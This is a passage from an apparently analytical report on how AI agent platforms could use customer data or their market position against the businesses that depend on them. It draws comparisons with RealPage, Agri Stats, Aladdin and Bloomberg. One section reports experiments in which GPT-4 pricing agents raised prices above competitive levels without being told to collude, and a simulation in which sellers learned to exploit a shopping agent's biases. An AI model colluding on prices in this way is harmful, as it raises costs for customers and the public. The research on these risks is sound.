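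Article 6(2) binds only companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only for data from the services named in the designation or offered together with them. Amazon's store is one such service. As of late 2026, no agent platform has a designation of its own. The Act's list of services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but has no category for AI models or agents.

The recent designations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services may indirectly bring some agent platforms under Article 6(2). If Azure's designation extends to AI Foundry, the article will apply from June 2027 to the traces of firms that build agents there, but not to their traces on OpenAI's or Anthropic's own platforms.

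Even where it applies, the rule protects a customer only from a gatekeeper that competes with that customer. Suppose Microsoft learned from an insurer's traces how to handle water damage and sold a better claims agent to every other insurer. The insurer would lose its lead over its rivals, but Microsoft does not sell home insurance, so it would arguably not be competing with the insurer. The small firm that sells invoice-checking software has a much better claim, because Microsoft could sell a rival product. Article 6(2) therefore protects software companies that build on a platform more than businesses that use it in their own work. An insurer would depend mainly on its contract to stop cross-customer learning.

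### Incentives, and the difficulty of proving misuse

Platforms have an incentive to enter their customers' markets, and they tend to choose the successful ones. The strength of the incentive depends partly on how much the platform already earns from the customer. The FTC says many sellers pay Amazon close to half of their revenue, so Amazon gives up a large fee when it replaces a seller's sale with its own. A software firm might earn $500,000 a year from an agent and pay the model provider $20,000 of that. A provider that took over the business would give up only that $20,000, though it would also have to find and support the customers.

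Fear of driving customers away discourages providers from copying them. The Android developers shifted their efforts elsewhere when Google threatened their apps, and a provider that became known for copying would probably see firms hold back their best methods or change platform. This deterrent works best when customers can see what the provider did, as they can with a biased ranking, whereas the misuse of traces might never become known.

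The Commission's experience suggests how hard it is to find out whether a platform uses its customers' data to compete with them. It was asking Amazon about its data in November 2016, and it could compel answers and fine the company for false ones. Six years later it had a detailed account of how data flowed into Amazon's systems, but it settled without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. The Google Shopping case took even longer, about 14 years from the opening of the investigation to the final judgment, although the main evidence was on public web pages. The argument there was mostly about whether the conduct was illegal, since nobody could seriously dispute how the results looked.

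Internal evidence can also be deleted or withheld. In February 2026 the FTC asked Judge Chun to assume that Amazon had used self-deleting messages to hide that its pricing rules were anticompetitive, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. Amazon denies hiding anything. In July the judge ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal advice and to review the rest again. By then the FTC's lawsuit had lasted almost three years, and the FTC has far more resources than a software firm that suspects its provider of using its data to compete with it.

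A regulator with access to the records could test for misuse statistically. It could control for public information about each product, such as sales rank and reviews, and check whether the platform's choices also follow facts that only the platform knows, such as refund rates. If Amazon avoided products with high refund rates even when their public ratings were good, that would be hard to explain unless it had used the private data. The regulator could then check whether the pattern faded after the 2022 commitments took effect. The test would be much weaker for an agent platform that launches two or three products a year. An inspector there would have to compare a log of who opened which customer's traces with a list of who worked on the competing product.

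## AI providers entering their customers' businesses

A shopper on Amazon sees a list of products and picks one. On an agent platform, an insurer may ask its agent to check a plumber's invoice and leave the agent to pick the tool. A small firm that sells an invoice-checking tool then depends on a choice that neither it nor the insurer sees.

### How the company behind the agent can take over a specialist's work

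Hydari and Muzaffar study firms like this one, which sell AI products for a single field such as accounting or law. Founders and investors now often advise such firms to "go headless", which means giving up their own user interfaces and letting general-purpose agents call their expertise as a service. This appeals to small firms because the agents' providers reach far more users than they can, but a firm that does it loses contact with its customers.

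The provider can then take the work by envelopment, which means using its existing customers and interface to absorb the specialist product's function. If its agent starts checking invoices, an insurer that already pays for the agent has little reason to pay for a separate checker. The provider can also leave the product alone and steer work away from it, for instance by changing which tool its agent tries first. Or it can learn from how insurers use the product. Even under a contract that forbids training on content, it can see which checks they request most and which results they correct, and then build substitutes for the valuable checks.

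Open protocols don't prevent any of this. The Model Context Protocol lets the invoice checker connect to any compatible agent, which makes it easier to serve customers of several providers. But the protocol governs only how an agent calls a tool, and the provider still decides whether its agent calls the invoice checker. Hydari and Muzaffar write, "The interface is portable; the economic position may not be." A firm that adapts its product closely to one provider's agent becomes more dependent on that provider, even if every connection follows the open standard.

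A negotiated contract helps more, because it can require notice of changes and restrict the use of data, but it can't cover everything. A deal that gives the firm 80% of the revenue from each check is worth half as much if the agent sends it half as many invoices. Providers can also close a whole programme, as OpenAI did with the plugins it launched in 2023 with partners such as Wolfram. Hydari and Muzaffar don't measure how often agents steer work away from specialists, so they explain what a provider could do more than what providers usually do.

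### Whether sign-off and evidence protect the specialist

Hydari and Muzaffar expect many specialists to survive anyway. They rely on the economist David Teece's 1986 argument that the profits from an invention often go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it. EMI developed the CT scanner, but General Electric and Siemens had the factories, hospital sales teams and service networks, and they captured most of the value.

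In accounting or medicine, a general model may soon match the specialist's AI. It is harder to replace a licensed professional's signature, a regulated procedure, a record system that everyone trusts or the evidence trail behind a conclusion. Even when a conclusion is correct, an auditor has to show what it was based on and who reviewed it. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore advise firms to let outside agents call the tasks that are easy to check, such as reading the total off an invoice, and to keep control of the ones that somebody may have to defend in court. They also think providers have little reason to build systems such as audit trails, because one made for auditors is useless in a hospital, while better planning helps an agent in every field.

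The argument has merit, but it applies better to professionals than to the firms that sell them software. DIGIT reports that Anthropic said licensed attorneys should review its legal product's output before relying on it. A company's lawyer can review output from Anthropic's product as easily as output from a specialist firm's. The specialist firm therefore keeps its customers only if it also holds records that the lawyer needs, and agent platforms already produce a detailed record of everything their agents read and did. The incentive argument is also weaker now that AI has made software for a single field much cheaper to write.

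Hydari and Muzaffar accept that accountability can move. Lawyers in large lawsuits once reviewed documents one by one, and software now does much of the sorting. Robo-advisers manage portfolios but still owe clients an investment adviser's legal duties. A task that a specialist controls today could become an ordinary component within several years.

### When a supplier gains by giving rivals worse service

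A provider can also disadvantage a specialist more quietly, by selling it worse access to the model than its own application gets. Besanson models this with a provider that faces several identical rivals. The provider first sets the price of access and the quality of service that each application gets. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter. Then the provider and the rivals that entered choose how much to invest and what to charge, and customers pick an application.

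Suppose the rivals' access brings the supplier $1 million a year in profit. Slower service for them would push some of their customers to the supplier's own application, which would earn it another $300,000. That pays only if the supplier loses less than 30% of its profit from access. In the model, the gap between the quality the supplier gives itself and the quality it gives rivals is

(1/γ) × [α m s₀ (1 − s₀ + s) − pρη/q].

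As in Besanson's condition for self-preferencing, the first term in the brackets is what the supplier's own application gains, and the second is the access income the supplier loses when rivals leave. Outside the brackets, γ measures how fast the cost of better service rises.

The model has only one supplier, so it overstates the incentive where rivals can switch to another company's AI model. Besanson notes that routing software increasingly lets them do this. The model also assumes that rivals know what service they will get before they enter. In a two-period version, the supplier treats everyone well while they build on its AI model, then lowers the quality until they are only just willing to stay. If switching would cost a rival $300,000, the supplier can leave that rival up to $300,000 worse off without losing its business.

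A supplier can also keep its best model from rivals altogether. Besanson's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to only about 12 partners in April 2026. Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for that restriction, since Anthropic cited safety and the partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft.

Besanson ranks Google and OpenAI as the providers with the most to gain from discrimination, with quality gaps of 0.27 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's gap is about 0.02 in the consumer market, but Besanson flags its coding business as a higher risk. These numbers are unreliable because, with the values listed for Google (model share of quality α = 0.8, profit margin m = 0.4, γ = 1 and 20 rivals), the formula can't produce a gap above about 0.08, whatever the market shares. Besanson presents the figures as a rough comparison, not estimates, and the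 ranking is best read as a judgment about which providers sell most directly to users.

Outsiders could test whether a provider favors its own product by sending identical requests through that product and through the provider's developer interface, then comparing speed, errors and limits over several months. As of April 2026, nobody had published systematic measurements. Developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 got worse before Anthropic released its successor. Anthropic denied deliberately diverting computing power from Opus 4.6, and Besanson points out that an ordinary shortage would have looked the same.

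### Windsurf, Cursor and Claude Code

Providers first competed with large customers in coding. Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor* estimates that selling model access brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in March 2025, when Claude was the default model in coding tools such as Cursor and Windsurf. Anthropic had launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, the month before.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said he had less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. The American Bazaar reports that Windsurf wanted to pay for its full capacity and could not get enough from other companies that host Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and said computing power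 was also scarce, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). OpenAI's takeover later fell through.

Anthropic acted openly, and it needed no private knowledge of Windsurf's business to make this decision because the takeover was in the news. Many companies would refuse to supply a competitor's future subsidiary. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a provider can act against a firm that depends on its model than of how a provider might use that firm's private knowledge.

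Claude Code is a clearer case of a provider entering a customer's business. Its annualised revenue was $2.5 billion by February 2026, and Besanson puts its share of AI programming tools at 54%. Sacra notes that the product gives Anthropic its own usage data, but those data come from people who use Claude Code, not from Cursor's customers. There is no public evidence that Anthropic used Cursor's traffic to design Claude Code. Cursor's success was public, and Anthropic's engineers write software, so they could judge what a good coding tool needed. Anthropic's sales records would also have shown how fast demand from coding tools was growing. That is non-public information about customers, but any supplier learns as much from its own sales.

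Cursor kept growing after its supplier began competing with it. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in February 2026 to $3 billion at the end of April, although IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts it nearer $2.6 billion. Cursor also developed its own coding model, Composer, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to buy the company for $60 billion. According to The Decoder, competition from OpenAI and Anthropic probably made a rich owner more attractive to Cursor. A ten-person company whose product is an invoice checker is unlikely to get such an offer.

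### The Cowork plug-ins and the fall in software shares

On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released 11 open-source plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The plug-in for legal teams reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts incoming non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. On February 3, shares in Thomson Reuters fell 16%, RELX 14% and Wolters Kluwer 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. All three sell legal information and software. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports that an S&P index of software companies lost 4%, or more than $285 billion in value, and that shares recovered slightly after news of partnerships.

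Thomson Reuters is also a partner of Anthropic, which has a negotiated agreement to work with CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant. But the fall in Thomson Reuters' shares is weak evidence about whether Anthropic learned anything from the partnership, because investors were estimating future competition and had been nervous about AI since the previous summer.

General capability and visible demand explain the legal plug-in well. Other companies already sold tools that sort non-disclosure agreements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026). Mark Allen, who runs legal operations at the property company Zillow, said some legal software amounted to "glorified prompts". Independent developers without access to Anthropic's customer records soon wrote plug-ins that did similar jobs to other business software. Anthropic's plug-ins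 are open source, so a law firm that suspected the company of copying the firm's private rules could look for them in the instructions. No public evidence suggests that any customer's private knowledge went into the plug-ins, but reading them would not reveal whether usage statistics helped Anthropic decide which ones to build.

The plug-in also didn't compete with much of the specialists' business. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* judged that it threatened Thomson Reuters' legal database less than the software that automates lawyers' work, which had become a major focus for the company's growth. Sheena Ferrari, a former head of legal operations at several technology companies, told Bloomberg Government that she would have to hire someone to set up the plug-in, and that specialist products connect better to other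 software. Harvey, a legal AI start-up valued at $8 billion, said the release didn't change its strategy and that Claude remained one of the models its customers used, though it would probably have said so even if it were worried. Andy Wishart of the contract software company Agiloft didn't consider Anthropic a direct competitor yet, but he expected it to build more legal products.

### Ready-made agents for finance

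Anthropic launched ten ready-made agents for finance at an event in New York on May 5, 2026. According to *AI agents are changing SaaS* (MK, 2026), they prepare pitch books for bankers, analyse companies' earnings, check customers' identities and close the monthly accounts. Banks previously used junior analysts or specialised software for this work.

Again, there is no public evidence that Anthropic took the methods from a customer's traces. Every large bank does these tasks, textbooks describe most of them, and the rules on identity checks are public. Banks may well have told Anthropic which agents they wanted, but suppliers commonly ask customers what to build next. A bank would have more reason to worry if a later version handled unusual cases in a way that only its own staff had used.

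MK also quotes Vishal Singh, the co-founder of an Indian AI start-up, who expects agents to sit on top of business software without replacing it. Singh thinks products that only provide an interface for a narrow task are vulnerable, while those that hold customer records, permissions and a company's history can survive as infrastructure. His view is close to Hydari and Muzaffar's. If he is right, the surviving products would depend on the agents that use them.

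### Deployment companies formed with investors

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a company that sends engineers into other businesses to rebuild their work around AI. Anthropic formed its company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. According to Anthropic (2026), the new company serves mid-sized businesses and has access to hundreds of companies through its investors' network. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices, where engineers would work with clinicians who know where time goes during a shift and build tools around that knowledge. Quartz (2026) reports that the new company also works directly with Anthropic's research and product staff.

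OpenAI owns most of its Deployment Company and controls it. OpenAI (2026) says that the company started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment and consulting firms, and that about 150 engineers and specialists were to join it from Tomoro, a consultancy OpenAI agreed to buy. These firms sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. OpenAI expects the arrangement to help it "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to more organisations.

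OpenAI is therefore openly planning to learn from its work across customers, whereas general capability and visible demand are enough to explain Anthropic's coding, legal and finance products. OpenAI's plan is the best evidence in these episodes that knowledge from inside customers' businesses will shape what a provider sells. It isn't evidence of misuse, since a solution pattern could be as general as checking invoices before payment instead of afterwards. Neither company has published an example of a pattern that moved between customers, so outsiders can't tell how specific the patterns are.

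A buyout firm that owns both a customer and a stake in the deployment company may have less reason than an independent owner to insist on strict confidentiality. If the customer is an insurer and its best methods reach other insurers, the insurer loses, but the buyout firm might still gain overall through its stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investors also have a guaranteed return of 17.5% a year for five years. If that covers the full $4 billion, it comes to $700 million a year, which is a strong incentive to reuse work across customers.

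These companies compete most directly with consultants. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's venture. Bain, Capgemini and McKinsey invested in OpenAI's consulting arm. *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (Axios, 2026) suggests that they may come to understand OpenAI's plans better, or may be helping to pay for their own replacement. Anthropic says that consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte still lead its work with the largest companies.

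In all of these cases, the provider entered the business of a company that sells software or advice. None of the products underwrites insurance, lends money or represents a client in court. An insurer is therefore less at risk of direct competition from the provider than a firm that sells invoice-checking software to insurers.

### Reputation and competition as restraints

A provider that treats its customers badly risks losing them, but the Windsurf episode suggests that this risk is modest when the provider can give a commercial reason. Mohan complained publicly, but Anthropic's annualised revenue still grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion in March 2026. Customers would probably react much more strongly to proof that a provider had copied their confidential methods, but they are unlikely to get it.

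OpenAI has tried to reassure software companies. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters at the launch of Frontier that the company was "not going to build everything ourselves" and that Frontier could help software companies reach large customers, Goldman reports. The first claim is surely true, since no company could build everything, but a software firm can't tell from it whether OpenAI will build a competitor to its product.

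Competition among providers has had a more visible effect. Microsoft added Claude to Copilot between September 2025 and March 2026, even though it had invested billions in OpenAI and could have steered Copilot's users to OpenAI's models. Besanson attributes the change to competition and pressure from regulators. Copilot's share of paying AI users had fallen from 18.8% to 11.5% in the six months to January. The invoice-checking firm also benefits from competition among providers if it can run on several models.

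But competition also makes providers more likely to launch products of their own. If Anthropic stays out of contract review to keep legal software firms as customers and OpenAI enters anyway, those firms lose business and buy less from Anthropic. Anthropic then loses income from selling access to its models and has no legal product to make up for it. Each provider therefore has a reason to enter before the others do, even if all of them would prefer to keep selling to the specialists.

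## Companies that already see a whole industry's data

If most firms in an industry rely on the same provider, it can change how they compete even if it doesn't compete with them itself. Agent platforms are too new to show what effect this has, but other companies have held internal data from many competing firms for decades. RealPage has landlords' rents, Agri Stats has meat processors' accounts, BlackRock runs risk software for competing fund managers, and Bloomberg can see how banks use its terminals.

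A supplier in this position could use what it knows to compete with its customers and take business from them. It could instead coordinate them so that they compete less with each other. The customers usually gain from that, while the people who buy from them or sell to them lose. Or it could make all of its customers depend on one method, and they would then make the same mistake at the same time, even if no data passed between them.

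### RealPage's recommended rents

RealPage is the largest US seller of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. Two of its three pricing products used competing landlords' confidential data, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage pulled this data from landlords' rent-collection and accounting software, some of which it also sells.

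The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. It alleged that the company's software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for recommended rents, and that recommendations could exceed the ceiling but not fall below the floor. RealPage also hosted meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategy. The department also made a monopoly claim, arguing that RealPage had collected so much confidential data that other software companies could not compete without making similar deals with landlords. This argument resembles the claim that seeing data from across an industry gives a company a lasting lead, but the case settled before a court could test it.

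RealPage replies that its customers set their own rents, can reject any recommendation and often do. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, blames high rents on a shortage of housing. He told Real Estate News (2026) that the disputed software brought in only 7% of the company's revenue. The pooled data may still have helped RealPage sell its other products.

Estimates of the harm vary. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heon Kim put the increase in rent at about $25 a month per apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put it at about $70.

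RealPage bought YieldStar, one of the two products, in 2002. The first lawsuits came 20 years later, after a ProPublica investigation. A judge approved the federal settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV. The settlement treats two uses of landlords' non-public data differently.

- When the software calculates a rent, it may generally use only the building owner's own data and public data. A building with less than two years of records may borrow data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area.
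- When RealPage trains its models, it may use other landlords' data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Existing models may not pick out effects narrower than a state, and new ones may not go below the national level.

RealPage must also let landlords override any recommendation, and it must not pay them to accept one. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts up to seven years.

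Nine states are still suing RealPage, and a court refused to dismiss their case around the end of September, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). In October, a different court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a class action by renters against RealPage and about 50 landlords (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

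### How a shared recommendation can raise prices without an agreement

Suppose two apartment buildings compete for tenants. If a building charges p dollars a month and its rival charges r, the number of apartments it lets is

180 − p/10 + r/50.

When both charge $1,000, each lets 100 apartments and collects $100,000 a month. Neither could collect more by changing only its own rent.

Now both landlords start using the same pricing software, which treats each building separately. To measure how tenants react to rent, it raises both rents by $50 in the same month. A building that raised its rent alone would lose five tenants. Here each building also gains one tenant because its rival became more expensive, so its net loss is only four. The software therefore underestimates how much tenants care about rent. Using that estimate, it calculates that the best rent is $1,125 and recommends this to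 both landlords. Each then lets 90 apartments and collects $101,250.

Neither landlord agreed to anything or saw the other's data. Each notices only that using the software brings in an extra $1,250 a month. The remaining tenants pay $125 more, and ten more apartments in each building stand empty. The landlords would have chosen the same rent if they had colluded to maximise their joint income.

The arrangement is fragile, because a landlord who rejected the recommendation and charged about $1,013 would collect roughly $102,500. Rents stay high only while landlords accept the software's recommendations and rarely try other prices, so the settlement's rules on overriding recommendations matter more than they appear to.

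The example also shows that pooled data is neither necessary nor sufficient for higher prices. Software with both buildings' records could correctly work out the effect of the rival's rent. It would then recommend $1,000 if it maximized each landlord's income separately, or $1,125 if it maximized their total income. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, made a related objection to the RealPage settlement, telling Common Dreams that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

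### Agri Stats and the meat processors

Agri Stats, founded in 1985, came to hold the accounts of nearly all the large US chicken, pork and turkey processors. According to the government's complaint, printed in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), a specialist spent two to three weeks at a new customer's site matching its ledgers to Agri Stats' categories. After that, transferring the data took little effort. Agri Stats audited the figures, converted them to common measures and sent them back as reports on costs, output, wages and prices. A processor had to supply complete data on all its plants to receive the reports.

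This rule helps explain why the company's position lasted. A processor that left would no longer see its rivals' figures, so each had a reason to stay as long as the others did. When the pork company Seaboard dropped out in 2017, an executive at its competitor Smithfield wrote to ask when it would be back.

The weekly sales reports compared a processor's prices with its competitors'. One report showed a seller of marinated drumsticks that its price was the seventh-highest among eight companies, and how much revenue it was giving up by charging less than the average. A seller in that position can raise its price without much fear of losing customers, since nearly all its competitors already charge more. The reports did not show how much it could earn by cutting prices and selling more. Agri Stats also sold advice, which a Smithfield executive summed up as "Just raise your price," and sometimes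 sent the same consultant to several competitors.

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats' reports showed was low as they were to cut one that the reports showed was high. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. Rysman estimated that, after allowing for other influences, pork prices then fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began a bacon report and fell by about 8.6% after the report ended.

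These are unusually direct measurements of what pooled data can do, but they come from one side's expert in a case that never reached trial. Companies accused of fixing prices may also compete harder while being sued, whether or not they still receive reports. The bacon result is useful because prices moved in opposite directions when the report started and when it stopped. Agri Stats says its reports helped producers cut costs and expand output, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). The government accepts that shared data can help weaker firms copy efficient methods, but says it can also discourage firms from inventing them.

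Most of the gain went to the processors. Agri Stats collected fees for its reports, and for five years it was a subsidiary of the drug company Eli Lilly, which spun it off after the lawsuits began. Agri Stats had data on almost every plant in the industry but did not become the industry's most powerful company. The processors could use that data, while Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to the grocers and restaurants that bought their meat.

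The Justice Department and six states proposed a settlement with Agri Stats on May 7, 2026, shortly before the trial was due to start. The company must stop its sales reports. It may still report on costs and production, but only as averages across the industry or a quarter of it, using data at least 45 days old on average. It must offer most of these reports for sale to anyone in the country, including grocers. A court must find that the final judgment is in the public interest, but an interim order has bound Agri Stats to the terms since May 18.

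The American Economic Liberties Project objects that the deal still lets Agri Stats send consultants to competing processors, with only a promise that they will not advise on prices (*Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*). Private cases are ending gradually. In September a judge approved a settlement with chicken consumers that changes Agri Stats' behaviour but pays them nothing (Vickers 2026, *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*). Some turkey buyers' claims against Tyson can still go to trial (Law360, *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit*).

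### BlackRock's Aladdin

BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, began building Aladdin in 1988 to track its own investments and has sold it to other firms since about 2000. The software records what a client owns, estimates how the portfolio would react to events such as a rise in interest rates, and processes trades. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that a third of Aladdin's 240 clients together had $21.6 trillion on the system. Its users included BlackRock's largest competitors, Vanguard and State Street's fund business.

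BlackRock therefore has more opportunity to use its customers' data to compete with them than RealPage, which doesn't own apartments, or Agri Stats, which doesn't slaughter chickens. A fund manager who knew what Vanguard was about to buy could make money by buying first. BlackRock says it keeps outside clients' data separate and that its fund managers cannot see other firms' portfolios. It has good reasons to do this. Trading on a client's confidential orders can break securities law, and technology services brought BlackRock about $1.6 billion in 2024, roughly 8% of its revenue.

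In a quarter of a century, no public case has shown BlackRock using Aladdin clients' data against them. This alone is weak evidence, because outsiders could easily miss such misuse. Sophisticated rivals had the most to lose and could pay for alternatives, yet they chose to keep their portfolios on Aladdin, which is stronger evidence. Customers can switch to a competing system such as Charles River, which State Street bought in 2018, but moving years of records and procedures is slow.

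Regulators and commentators have worried more about many firms depending on the same provider. The Economist warned in 2013 that investors who used the same system might come to see risks in the same way. If Aladdin's models understated the danger of some kind of bond, many firms might hold too much of it and then try to sell together. In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, asked for comments on the risk of many fund managers relying on one or a few companies for services such as pricing and risk management.

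BlackRock replies that Aladdin does not tell clients what to buy and that they can choose their own assumptions. This reduces the danger, but clients who keep the default settings will still get similar answers. Nobody has publicly traced a market crash to Aladdin, but there is better evidence that shared methods in general can cause trouble. In August 2007 many hedge funds that picked shares with similar statistical models lost heavily within a few days, while the overall market moved much less. They had no common supplier, so using different software would not have protected them.

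### Bloomberg's journalists and its terminal customers

Bloomberg sells terminals that give traders prices, news and a messaging system, and also runs a large news organisation. In 2013 it had more than 300,000 terminal subscribers, who each paid about $20,000 a year. Its journalists could see when a subscriber had last logged in, how often they used broad categories of functions, and what they had written to the help desk. Bloomberg said the journalists could not see subscribers' trades, private messages or which securities they looked up.

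Goldman Sachs complained after a Bloomberg reporter, asking whether a partner had left the firm, mentioned that the partner had not logged in to Bloomberg recently. Bloomberg cut off its journalists' access, and the story became public that May. Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, Matthew Winkler, apologised and said the practice went back to the 1990s. The US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank looked into it. Bloomberg commissioned outside reviews and appointed an executive to oversee how it handled clients' data.

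The journalists were using customer data for a different part of Bloomberg's business, although they were not competing with banks. They needed no confidential documents, because the time of someone's last login was enough to suggest that he had lost his job. The metadata that AI providers collect could reveal similar things. If an insurer's AI agents suddenly stop handling new policies in Florida, someone who sees only the number of tasks might guess that the insurer is leaving the state.

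Bloomberg's customers learned about this because one reporter carelessly mentioned it to the bank. Most of them stayed, and Bloomberg still leads its market. A trader who gives up the terminal loses contact with the many others who use its messaging system, which is a reason to stay regardless of what Bloomberg's journalists could see.

### How far the comparison carries to agent platforms

RealPage handles data on rents and Aladdin handles data on portfolios, while an agent platform can handle an insurer's claims, hiring, purchasing and legal work, and do the same range of work for firms in many other industries at once. It could therefore learn more about each firm, and compare more firms, than any of these suppliers.

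OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, however, put them closer to BlackRock than to RealPage or Agri Stats. Landlords and meat processors knew that RealPage and Agri Stats pooled their data, and the processors paid Agri Stats for it. The two AI companies' standard terms would not let them give one insurer data on another's current payouts.

But a customer can agree to different terms, and the processors' behaviour suggests that many would. A provider might offer home insurers a service that shows each of them what the others pay plumbers. Every insurer that pays more than average would know where to cut, and the plumbers would be paid less. A contract that protects insurers' data would not help the plumbers, because they are not a party to it, so they would have to rely on competition law.

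US insurers have legally pooled some data for decades. A 1945 federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law where states regulate it. The Insurance Services Office collects insurers' records of past losses so they can estimate future claims, and a small insurer would find it very hard to price policies without these figures. Around 1990 the office stopped recommending full premiums and began publishing only expected losses, leaving each insurer to add its own costs and profit. An industry can therefore share knowledge about risks without receiving a common price.

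The RealPage settlement suggests how regulators might limit agents' use of rivals' data. Letting an agent read a rival's current claims while it decides a payout resembles what the settlement forbids, while training a model on claims more than a year old resembles what it allows. A model can learn to recognise false invoices from old claims, even though they reveal little about what a rival pays today. A similar rule for agents could therefore make coordination harder while barely limiting what the provider learns across customers. The government stresses that it chose these limits for the rental market, and a court could set different ones for insurance.

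Contracts are less effective at stopping coordination that doesn't require pooled data. If several insurers let agents built on one model suggest premiums, the model could make the same misjudgment as the software in the rental example. US antitrust law may not prohibit this. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, because each hotel had bought it independently and the software did not share confidential data among them.

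### Research on many users of the same model

There is little evidence from real firms that use the same agents, and most of the available research consists of experiments and simulations. In work first posted in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on the language model GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. Insurers that write their own instructions may therefore get different results from the same model, but an insurer that accepts the provider's default wording probably gives up some independence.

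Using different providers helps less than one might expect, because their models can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

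When agents share a mistake, outsiders can also exploit all of them in the same way. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a shopping platform with six sellers and an AI agent that chose products for shoppers. The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error what made the agent buy, without communicating with each other. Shoppers ended up with 37% less value, measured as quality minus price, mostly because the agent preferred products near the top of the list. Sellers' tricks did serious harm only when the platform ranked products purely by what sellers paid. When quality also counted, the tricks did shoppers no harm on average.

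Affonso argues that AI agents are easier to exploit than people because people have different weaknesses, while one AI system reacts the same way in millions of purchases. The simulation replaced the agent with a formula based on biases measured in earlier models, so the 37% should not be taken as a forecast. It also concerned shoppers rather than companies, but the argument about uniform weaknesses still seems to apply to insurers. A contractor who discovers which wording gets an inflated invoice past one insurer's agent could use it at every insurer with the same model and similar checks. The provider could also fix the weakness for all of those insurers at once, which would not be possible if each used a different system.

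The same trade-off applies to accidental faults. Suppose each of ten insurers' claims systems has a 5% chance of failing badly in any year. If the failures are independent, at least one system fails in about 40% of years, but the insurer's competitors can usually take over some of the work. If all ten insurers depend on one system with the same 5% risk, 95% of years pass without trouble and in the rest all ten fail together, so the average number of failures is the same. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, and many of the airlines' usual backups were down as well.

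## From commercial advantage to concentrated power

Agri Stats held the accounts of almost every large American meat processor, yet its income came from the fees those processors paid. A provider that knew the insurance industry equally well might also rely on insurers for its income. Whether its knowledge gave it power would depend on what else it had and on what kind of power is meant.

### Three kinds of power

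Market power is the ability to keep prices above costs without losing many customers. A common measure is the Lerner index,

(p − c) / p,

where p is the price and c is the cost of serving one more customer. A provider that charges an insurer $2 million a year for agents that cost $1.2 million to run has an index of 0.4. For an AI company this figure alone proves little, because the margin also has to pay for training the next model. Better evidence would be margins that stayed high for years while rivals with similar models tried to undercut them.

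A provider doesn't need a large market share to have bargaining power over a firm that depends on it. A provider with 5% of the market can have that power over an insurer that has built its claims department around the provider's agents. Evidence of it would be established customers accepting worse terms at renewal than new customers get for the same service.

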